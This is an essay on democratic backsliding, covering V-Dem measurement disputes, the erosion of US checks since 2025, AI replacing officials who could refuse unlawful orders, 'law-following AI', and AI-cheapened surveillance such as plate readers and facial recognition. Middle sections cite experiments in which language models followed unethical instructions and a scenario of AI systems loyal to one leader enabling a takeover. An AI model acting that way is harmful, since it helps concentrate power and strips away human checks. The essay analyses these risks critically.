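V-Dem's latest annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 countries that are becoming less democratic and 18 that are becoming more so. The 44 are home to 41% of the world's population. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are. The survey covers events up to the end of 2025, so it predates Hungary's election of April 2026.

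The number of declining countries peaked at 50 in 2021. Nord and colleagues warn that the fall since then is little comfort, because a country also leaves the list once its new autocracy is stable, as Russia and Turkey did. Not all 44 countries are cases of executive aggrandizement. Some have had military coups, such as Mali and Burkina Faso, and others were already autocracies and have become harsher.

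How V-Dem compiles the list matters for slow erosion. Each country has a score between 0 and 1 for electoral democracy. A country joins the list when yearly falls of more than 0.01 add up, over several years, to more than 0.1. If it lost 0.015 a year, it would qualify only in the seventh year. The threshold prevents false alarms, but it means that the slowest declines appear late. Croatia joined the list in the 2026 report with a decline that V-Dem dates from 2012, and Cambodia with one that it dates from 2015. (V-Dem also revises old scores every year, which may account for part of the delay.)

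The electoral score measures the quality of elections and freedoms such as speech and association. It leaves out how well courts and the legislature restrain the executive, which V-Dem rates separately. A leader could therefore weaken those two checks considerably without putting the country on the list, as long as elections stayed fair and the press stayed free.

### The United States since 2025

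The United States is also new to the list. V-Dem's broader measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, includes the restraints that courts and legislatures place on the executive. On this index the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965. Most of the fall came in 2025, when the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179 and V-Dem stopped classing it as a liberal democracy. The speed is far from typical:

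| Country | Year before decline began | Fall in index by 2025 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 | 0.451 | 0.028 |
| Serbia | 2009 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| India | 2008 | 0.309 | 0.018 |
| United States | 2023 | 0.218 | 0.109 |

The pace of decline varies more than the averages show. Hungary took a little over four years to fall as far as the United States has, so nearly half of its decline came early. But according to Nord and colleagues, only six countries have fallen further in a single year since 2000. Five had military coups, and in the sixth, Tunisia, the president carried out a coup himself.

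The experts' rating of how far Congress restrains the president fell by 29% in 2025, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century. Their rating for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues report that the administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had allocated. It also dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, who investigate misconduct inside government. President Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. When the Supreme Court later ruled against his tariffs, he imposed a new tariff under a different law.

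All of this happened quickly and openly, and opponents brought more than 600 lawsuits. But Congress, which the president's own party controlled, did little to stop him. The American case supports Haggard and Kaufman's point about legislatures, and it suggests that a leader whose party controls the legislature may not need to move in small steps.

The size of the fall is less certain than the direction. V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the free and fair vote of 2024. The midterm elections of November 2026 could raise or lower it. Nord and colleagues cite others who reached similar conclusions, including the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky and the Steady State, a group of more than 300 former national security and intelligence professionals. Their agreement adds some support, but it is not an independent check on V-Dem's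 experts because they are all judging the same events.

### Whether the experts are right

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) examines whether democracy is really declining worldwide, using indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections. If leaders everywhere were entrenching themselves, incumbents should be losing less often. The paper finds little sign of a global decline over the preceding decade.

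Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between these indicators and the expert ratings. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the indicators do not capture, or the experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage of threats to democracy, and now mark countries down for things they once overlooked. Little and Meng suspect that such bias explains at least part of the gap. They accept that democracy could be declining only in ways that take judgement to detect, but say that existing evidence does not justify that claim.

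Freedom House's ratings show seventeen years of gradual decline. Its reply to Little and Meng, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, argues that the two sides get different results because they use different ranges of indicators. Little and Meng count events such as election outcomes and the killing of journalists. Those counts could miss what happened in Hungary, where Orbán's government could withdraw advertising from a newspaper and let a friendly buyer take it over. Election outcomes may not reveal the change either, because Hungary held its elections on schedule and an incumbent who wins three in a row may just be popular.

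The reply is a good one, but if only experts can see the erosion, nobody else can easily tell whether it is real. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to solve this by working out how observable facts about a country correspond to expert scores. This should reduce the influence of the experts' mood, but it may miss a new way of weakening checks that leaves those facts unchanged.

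The dispute casts more doubt on the global trend than on the best-documented cases. If experts had generally become more pessimistic, they would have lowered scores nearly everywhere, which would not easily explain why Hungary lost more than half of its score while Denmark stayed near the top. The Hungarian laws are also public, so the evidence there does not rest on expert scores alone. The objection applies more strongly to the American score, since few countries get as much alarming news coverage, although the dismissals and the cancelled spending are documented.

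Neither kind of measure is enough to track slow erosion. Election results are easy to check but may change only after a leader is secure, while expert ratings can change sooner but may be wrong. A guide from the research network Democratic Erosion (2025) describes a further option, event data, which records individual acts of erosion and resistance as they happen. These records are hard to combine into a score for comparing countries, but they suit slow erosion because a change in who appoints judges or who can dismiss an inspector is usually public and dated, and can be recorded without judging the leader's motives. Somebody still has to decide when the entries add up to danger, and even specialists could not agree on that in Hungary and Turkey.

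## When AI replaces officials who could refuse

Leaders who weaken checks on their power, as Chávez and Erdoğan did, usually have to overcome resistance inside the state and find people who are willing and able to do the work. The more of that work AI systems do, the fewer willing people a leader needs. A government could hand the work to AI systems just to save money, long before anyone tries to exploit the change.

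### Why officials and soldiers are a check

A president's order has no effect until somebody carries it out. Whoever receives it can refuse, stall, ask for it in writing, tip off a journalist or testify about it later. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed Cox, but after a public outcry the administration appointed a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

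American law gives officials some reasons to refuse unlawful orders, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Law-Following AI*. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander-in-chief. Civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, although its extent is unclear. Officials who violate someone's rights may also be prosecuted or sued for damages, though immunity rules often block the lawsuits.

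Officials' ability to refuse orders is a very unreliable check on power. American soldiers, for example, carried out the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Refusal can also be undemocratic, as when officials obstruct a lawful policy because they dislike it. But a leader who cannot predict who will refuse has a reason not to give some orders.

### A workforce loyal to one leader

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and has to win and keep their loyalty. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence by replacing these people with systems that obey one person, and could later replace even the allies who helped. Their argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

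Most of their analysis concerns coups, which are a fast route to power, but one of their scenarios involves no coup. A popular president announces that AI systems will do much of the executive branch's work, and demands that these systems put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. Some officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead.

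The three writers expect heavy pressure for AI systems that follow the law, especially in government and the military, and do not expect systems to be loyal to leaders by default. But leaders would find obedient systems convenient even if they had no plan to seize power, and a war or epidemic could lead governments to deploy systems without the usual scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what a good system should do, because a president has real authority, instructions can conflict with laws, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is.

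Experiments offer some evidence that AI systems refuse less often than people. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which language models followed unethical instructions more often than people did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and the experiments involved cheating, which is very different from arresting a politician.

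The same research found that people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. Over 80% cheated when they could set the machine a goal instead of giving it explicit rules. This may matter as much as the machines' obedience, because a minister who tells a system to "reduce fraud as far as possible" never has to put an unlawful order into words. There may then be no order for anyone to refuse.

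### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose it takes 500 people to carry out an unlawful order, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The probability that nobody refuses is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI takes over most of the work and only 50 people are needed, the probability rises to 61%. With 5 people it is 95%, even though each person is still just as likely to refuse.

In practice, refusals are correlated, because people refuse when a court has ruled, when an order is outrageous or when a colleague has refused first. Suppose nine orders in ten look routine and nobody refuses them, while the tenth looks outrageous and each person has a 10% chance of refusing it. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the chance that nobody refuses is much higher than if refusals were independent. The last column shows the extreme case, in which either everyone refuses or nobody does.

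| People the order needs | Independent refusals | One order in ten looks outrageous | Everyone decides alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 96% | 99% |

A large staff therefore offers much less protection than the independent case suggests. But correlated refusals are far more likely to stop an operation that can go ahead without some of its people. Suppose it has 500 people and can lose up to 50. If people refuse independently, only 5 refuse on average, so they will practically never stop it. If refusals instead cluster on the one order in ten that looks outrageous, nearly half of those orders will draw more than 50 refusals, enough to stop the operation. A leader who moves in small steps can avoid this by making each order look routine.

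Copies of a single AI model tend to respond alike to the same order, so as a check on power, ten thousand copies are closer to one official than to ten thousand. If the model refuses a request, the operator can also reword it and try again, whereas a person who has refused once may warn others.

All these probabilities are invented. Nobody knows how often officials would refuse a seriously unlawful order, and the rate surely depends on the country and the order.

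### Four stages of delegation

Governments are unlikely to replace officials all at once. A minister might want the tax office to focus its audits of charities on those that criticise him.

The AI system drafts letters, but officials choose which charities to audit, read the accounts and sign the letters. An official who receives a list of the minister's critics can see what it is and refuse to use it, or show it to an inspector or a reporter.

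**AI recommends.** The system now gives each charity a risk score, perhaps with reasons, and suggests whom to audit. The official can reject any suggestion, but she sees only the charities the system selected. If critics of the government score slightly higher than others, each case may look reasonable, and only someone with all the scores could find the pattern. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can also shift a person's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility while she remains formally in charge.

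**The recommendation becomes the default.** Recommended audits go ahead unless an official stops them. To stop one, she has to write an explanation, and her manager may ask why she overrides the system more often than her colleagues do. If she has 200 cases to clear in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has two and a quarter minutes for each and can object only to what she notices in that time.

**AI decides.** No official handles the individual case. The charity can appeal, but it knows only its own file, and a court considers only the cases that somebody brings. The few people who write the system's instructions and can read its records are best placed to notice a slant, but they may work for the minister.

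*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in", "on" and "over" the loop. Roughly, people in the loop approve each case, people on the loop watch the system and step in when necessary, and people over the loop set the system's rules and review the overall results. This last group can oversee a very large number of decisions, but they discover harm to individuals late.

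An official may sign every decision until the last stage, so little changes on paper before then. The move from recommendation to default is the easiest to miss because it can happen without new software, when a manager raises the daily target.

### How well people check AI recommendations

Requiring an official to sign off on an AI's recommendation protects people only if the official would notice a bad one. Officials may miss bad recommendations because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a data-labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Officials also face extra effort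 when they must justify every override.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had little reason to take care over tasks such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. These results are more encouraging for experienced caseworkers than for anyone who has two minutes per case.

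*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

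Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials.

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot show this. It also favoured independent judgement, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. An official who sees the recommendation first has no earlier answer of her own to defend. None of these experiments tested whether people who noticed something unlawful would be willing to object.

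There is some evidence that people can take back discretion they have delegated, at least while those making the decisions are experienced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

Better AI may not improve human review. A 2016 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this type when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officials might therefore find it especially hard to catch a system that was right about nearly every charity and slanted only against the minister's critics.

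### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two scandals over welfare payments show how review can fail without any advanced AI, and without anyone trying to seize power.

Australia's scheme, later known as Robodebt, began in 2015. Software compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their average fortnightly income, calculated from yearly tax records. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits in the second. Her income averages A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights, so the software flags her for hiding earnings while on benefits. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing.

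Several checks failed to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was unlawful without new legislation. Front-line staff warned their superiors. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department did not appeal to a higher court or change the scheme. The government conceded only in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court, and promised refunds the following year. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

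Starting in 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores. If parents had made even a small mistake, the authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. An internal lawyer advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Until 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the harsh reading of the law that allowed full repayment demands. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

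The software was only partly to blame for the Dutch affair, because officials and judges chose the harshest penalty themselves. A single refusal or warning does little unless someone with power acts on it. In both countries, people inside the government objected, and their superiors ignored them.

Both governments eventually stopped, because courts, journalists and legislators outside the agencies could still force them to. That counts against the idea that delegation entrenches itself. But correction took more than four years in Australia and longer in the Netherlands, even though the victims knew something was wrong and could show it with their own documents. A charity that lost a few extra days to an audit might never suspect a pattern.

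### How far governments have gone

Most government uses of AI with good public documentation fall between recommendation and default. There is much less evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch system that applies benefit rules to individual applications. According to a public register of algorithms, it decides nothing automatically and a caseworker has the final say. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a database check goes wrong, the caseworker assumes that software which merely "implements the law" must be right, and someone loses benefits they are entitled to.

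One example close to the default stage is a British Home Office tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should pursue. According to documents the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the US Department of Government Efficiency, then a cost-cutting body within the administration, had an AI tool meant to help eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department had reportedly used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an official who told the *Post* that the "end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". This was one official's description of a goal, and is not evidence that AI had replaced anyone.

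Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received information within minutes for decisions that had once taken hours or days.

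If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about two in a billion in a group of 2,000 and 82% in a group of 20. This comparison exaggerates the change, because most of the 2,000 presumably never saw enough to judge whether a strike was lawful, and soldiers still have to approve the targets and carry out the strikes. But fewer people now know how the army chose a target, so fewer could object or testify afterwards.

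### AI built to refuse

AI might also be a better check than the people it replaces. An AI system has no career to protect, so it lacks the incentive that may keep a civil servant quiet until she has her pension. It could also record every instruction it receives. If one copy of a model refuses an unlawful order, the other copies probably will too, whereas human staff rarely manage to refuse together.

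O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that serve the person who directs them but refuse to break the law on that person's behalf. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when a violation might get their boss into trouble.

They use a hypothetical prison case to show why existing law would not be enough. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. To punish him, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden for damages, and the state will probably pay. Now suppose an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner cannot sue the system, because it is not a "person" under the civil rights statute. In this example the state has immunity and the medical staff are not liable because the forged note deceived them, so he cannot recover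 damages from anyone.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test whether AI agents follow the law before using them in sensitive roles, and to exclude those that fail. Their concern about lawsuits seems well founded. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the more than forty scholars at the August 2025 workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The proposal would also require the law to place duties on AI systems without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue for such duties in Spanish law.

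Developers cannot yet guarantee that a capable model will follow any given set of rules, and a model might behave lawfully in a test but not in use. Even if a model reliably followed the law, someone would have to decide whose interpretation it should use. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If AI agents accept them, a president can authorise the conduct that the agents were supposed to refuse, but if the agents reject them, software overrules an elected leader. *Law-Following AI* considers having agents predict what a court would decide, but disputes over many of the rules that bind the executive never reach a court.

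If government agents all behave the same way, one judge's ruling could change how every one of them acts. That judge would have enormous power and face enormous pressure, so the proposal would send such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Law-following AI would help least against a leader who changes the law first. Orbán's government passed its measures through parliament, so an AI system that followed Hungarian law would have carried them out without objection. It might have enforced them more thoroughly than people would. O'Keefe and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about laws that legislators never expected anyone to enforce fully. A human official can overlook a minor violation, resign over a law she finds intolerable or tell a reporter how the law is affecting people. Designers could allow AI systems some of that discretion, but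 then someone has to decide which lawful orders the systems may resist.

The proposal is strongest against flagrantly illegal orders, which human officials are also most likely to refuse. Even for those orders, its value depends on who can alter the system. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. A handful of engineers may be able to change a model's instructions in one afternoon, which would attract less attention than dismissing thousands of judges. Only people who can read the system's records would see the change, so a court or legislature would need access that the executive could not withdraw.

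## How surveillance becomes routine and spreads to new uses

A minister who wants to burden his critics with tax audits must first identify them. Governments already hold much of the information he would need, because they collected it to pay benefits, find stolen cars or control borders. Function creep is the use of data or a surveillance tool for purposes beyond the one that justified it. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) calls this surveillance creep.

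Suppose a town buys cameras that read licence plates so that its police can find stolen cars. The police keep every reading for thirty days in case an owner reports a theft late, so they also have a record of where innocent people drove. Because thieves cross town lines, the town links its database to a national network. Officers elsewhere can then search its readings, and some do so for reasons other than finding stolen cars. When the police next ask for more, perhaps to keep readings for a year or to add cameras that recognise faces, the council compares the request with the existing system rather than with having no cameras.

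The later steps take little effort, because the cameras are already up and a new use may need only a password or a changed setting. They are also hard to undo completely, because even if the town takes down its cameras, it can't take back readings that other agencies have copied.

### What AI makes cheap

Following someone used to be expensive, which limited how many people the police could follow. Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* compared the hourly cost of different methods. A covert car pursuit cost up to $275 an hour, while tracking a phone cost as little as 4 cents, according to Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone*. Phone tracking was therefore nearly 7,000 times cheaper. *The Cost of Surveillance* (Soltani, 2014) describes the test that Bankston and Soltani proposed to courts, under which a new technique violates people's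 reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper.

Those savings were in collecting information. People still had to interpret it, because older software could find the word "bomb" in a message but could not reliably tell a joke from a plan. Language models can do much more of the interpreting.

Suppose a government wants to read everything one person writes, plus transcripts of her calls, and this comes to about 15,000 English words a day. That is about 20,000 tokens, the word-pieces by which AI companies charge. When Anthropic released its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it charged $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At that rate, reading a day's text would cost 2 cents and writing a 500-token summary would add a quarter of a cent, or about $8.20 a year in total. An official who reads 250 words a minute would need an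 hour for each day's text. At $30 an hour, the official would cost about 1,300 times as much as the model.

Using the model to monitor a million people would cost about $8.2 million a year. Human readers would need a million hours a day to do the same work, which means 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. That is more than the roughly 90,000 full-time staff employed in 1989 by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police.

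This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the text, storing it and dealing with mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a hundred each day, officials would have 10,000 false alarms to check. At an hour each, that would take 1,250 people, a hundredth of the staff needed without the model. Far fewer people would therefore be in a position to refuse or talk to a reporter. The example shows that the cost of hiring readers would no longer prevent a government from reading its citizens' messages this way. It is not evidence that any democracy does so, which would be illegal in most of them.

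### Licence-plate readers in the United States

Lynnwood, a city near Seattle, went through most of the sequence in under a year. The Daily Herald's *Lynnwood becomes one of the 1st in the state to terminate Flock* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the council unanimously approved a $171,000 contract for 25 cameras from Flock Safety. A state grant for fighting car theft paid for most of it. The police meant to share readings only with Washington state agencies that had signed an agreement. But after the cameras went live in June, a "nationwide lookup" setting was on for nine days before the police chief turned it off. In that time, agencies in other states made more than 100,000 searches of Lynnwood's network, at least 16 of them directly related to immigration enforcement.

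Sixteen searches are a tiny share of 100,000, but it is more worrying that the police had not intended to share the data at all and that the company's representatives said they were not sure how it was happening. NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that officials in many other cities also learned afterwards that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched their data. Flock replies that each customer controls its own sharing. Jacobs reports in *A number of US cities are pulling the plug on Flock* that the company has also barred federal agencies from its national and state lookup tools.

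Many cities then stopped using Flock's cameras. The police in Flagstaff, Arizona, cut how long they kept data from 30 days to 14 and limited sharing to two local agencies, but the city gave up the cameras anyway. Lynnwood's council voted 7–0 to cancel its contract in February 2026. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). In November, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reported that the city's council had voted unanimously to shut off its cameras.

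These reversals are good evidence against the idea that people stop objecting once surveillance is routine. But they are few compared with the more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies that had contracts with Flock in early 2026. Many of the early exits were in liberal college towns, where immigration enforcement is unpopular, so a new use that most residents liked might have met much less resistance.

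### Health records, voter rolls and protesters

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, needs its members' addresses and identity numbers to run their coverage. The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data* describes how deportation officials obtained this information. In June 2025 the health department shared personal data on millions of members in a few states. In July it agreed to give the Department of Homeland Security daily access to the data of all 77 million members. The health department announced neither step publicly, but the Associated Press found out about both.

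Twenty-two states sued, and in August a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, blocked the sharing of their Medicaid data. From January 2026 he allowed Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to have addresses and other basic details of people living in the country illegally, but no sensitive medical records and nothing about citizens or legal immigrants in those states. Vollers notes in *ICE is using Medicaid data to find out where immigrants live* that the judge set no limits for the 28 states that had not sued.

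The order did not keep the data within those limits. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), the states' lawsuit revealed that ICE had given Medicaid data it was not supposed to have to Palantir, a data-analysis company. Even if a court forbids further transfers, someone still has to find every copy of the data already shared.

Courts have been more effective against another link between databases. In October 2026 a federal judge struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' full voter records and checking them against immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. That policy affected the distribution of power more than the plate readers did, because a false match could prevent a citizen from voting.

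Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged to Congress in June 2026 that his department had used facial recognition on protesters and had identified people at protests in Oregon. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports his testimony. It also reports that some people observing immigration officers found that the officers knew their names and where they lived.

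### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts an officer to possible matches. The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2025) limited the technology's first use in immigration enforcement to a trial at a port, with a watchlist of people subject to deportation orders. The department added that the policy would change with the law, technology and "accepted use".

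The UK's rules on facial recognition in immigration enforcement changed twice within a year. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* widened the watchlist in February 2026. New guidance in October covered places far from any border and allowed joint operations with the police, according to Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*. People who have overstayed a visa could now be on a watchlist, although overstaying is usually a civil matter, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

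| Policy | Whom officials may look for | Where |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | People returning in breach of a deportation order | A port |
| February 2026 | Also people wanted on a warrant for immigration-related crimes | One or more specified ports |
| October 2026 | Also people suspected of civil breaches, such as overstaying a visa | Also transport hubs, travel routes and events |

The trials had found very few people. At Holyhead, a Welsh port, the cameras recorded 10,264 faces and produced two correct alerts, using watchlists of up to 6,535 entries, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Such results could have ended the project, but they could also encourage officials to widen it, because the easiest ways to get more alerts are to use a longer watchlist and a busier location. The government's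 commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras told reporters that nobody had consulted him about the October policy and that immigration uses were outside his remit.

The police have also expanded their use of facial recognition, with better results. London's Metropolitan Police moved the cameras from vans to lampposts in Croydon for six months. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people walked past, and that the police made over 170 arrests and had one false alert. The force plans to use the cameras in the West End by the end of 2026 and across London from 2027. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports fewer arrests in Hampshire, where police scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests.

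British courts have changed how the police use facial recognition without stopping its growth. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use unlawful because its policy left officers too much discretion. The judgment in effect showed police forces what a lawful policy had to contain. Campaigners later made a similar argument in a lawsuit against the Metropolitan Police. The force responded in 2024 by removing categories such as "victims" and "associates" of wanted people from its watchlists, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2026, finding that the force's policy had clear enough criteria, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*.

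In 2012 the High Court ruled against the police over their retention of facial images, yet Merseyside Police recently had some 300,000 mugshots overdue for deletion. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the backlog has made the force reluctant to deploy facial recognition, so in this case the failure to delete data slowed its reuse.

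Parliament has yet to pass a law specifically on live facial recognition. *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that the force began scanning faces at London Bridge station the day before the government's public consultation on such a law closed. In November 2026 ministers proposed a law and a watchdog that could pause police deployments. Members of Parliament will probably debate rules for cameras that are already on lampposts, which is harder than deciding whether to allow the cameras at all.

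### Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble buy more cameras. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but has nothing to do with politics. In areas that had bought more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies also produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before. More unrest can therefore lead to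 more purchases, which help to produce better tools.

The weather evidence makes it less likely that the result merely reflects which places bought cameras. It doesn't rule out that the same governments also tightened control in other ways, and news reports may miss protests that the police stop early. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) similarly finds that digital surveillance in Chinese counties led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods. Spending may have fallen because rulers who know exactly who opposes them have less need to keep everyone else content.

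Both studies are about a country where the ruling party already controlled the courts and the press. They show that surveillance can help an autocracy resist protest, but they offer little evidence about whether it could turn a democracy into an autocracy. Surveillance also doesn't always keep rulers in power. The Stasi watched East Germans very closely, and their government still fell in 1989.

### Whether it silences people

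People may also censor themselves before anyone acts against them. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views fell abruptly, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on the comparison. This is what we would expect if people feared that reading about terrorism, though legal and harmless, would be misunderstood. But the Boston Marathon bombing that April may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, so the drop may partly reflect a return to normal.

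Other behaviour hardly changed. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found that interest in privacy rose only briefly and that most people went on using the web much as before. The difference may depend on how much people think they have to lose. Vollers describes court filings in which a clinic reported that a Chicago patient delayed her first prenatal visit until her third trimester because she feared that joining Medicaid would expose her husband to deportation. The clinic was supporting the states' lawsuit, so its report isn't a neutral estimate of how common such cases are, but the patient gave up much more than someone who avoids a Wikipedia article.

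Surveillance would only need to frighten the few people who expose abuses, such as officials who talk to reporters, for power to concentrate. Their silence would barely show up in general surveys or web traffic.

### Whether people get used to it

Evidence is mixed on whether people become more accepting of surveillance as they get used to it. If they do, each expansion would make the next easier. In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, researchers recorded ten volunteer households with cameras and microphones and logged their computer use for six months. Most participants adapted, partly by changing what they did in front of the cameras, but some reported anxiety and even rage. People can therefore adapt to surveillance without approving of it. Because the participants had volunteered, they also probably minded it less than most people would.

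Gill and Spriggs' *Assessing the Impact of CCTV* (2005), a British evaluation of ordinary security cameras, found that public support fell after installation in most of the areas surveyed, although it remained high. Support may have fallen because residents noticed that the cameras did less about crime than they had hoped.

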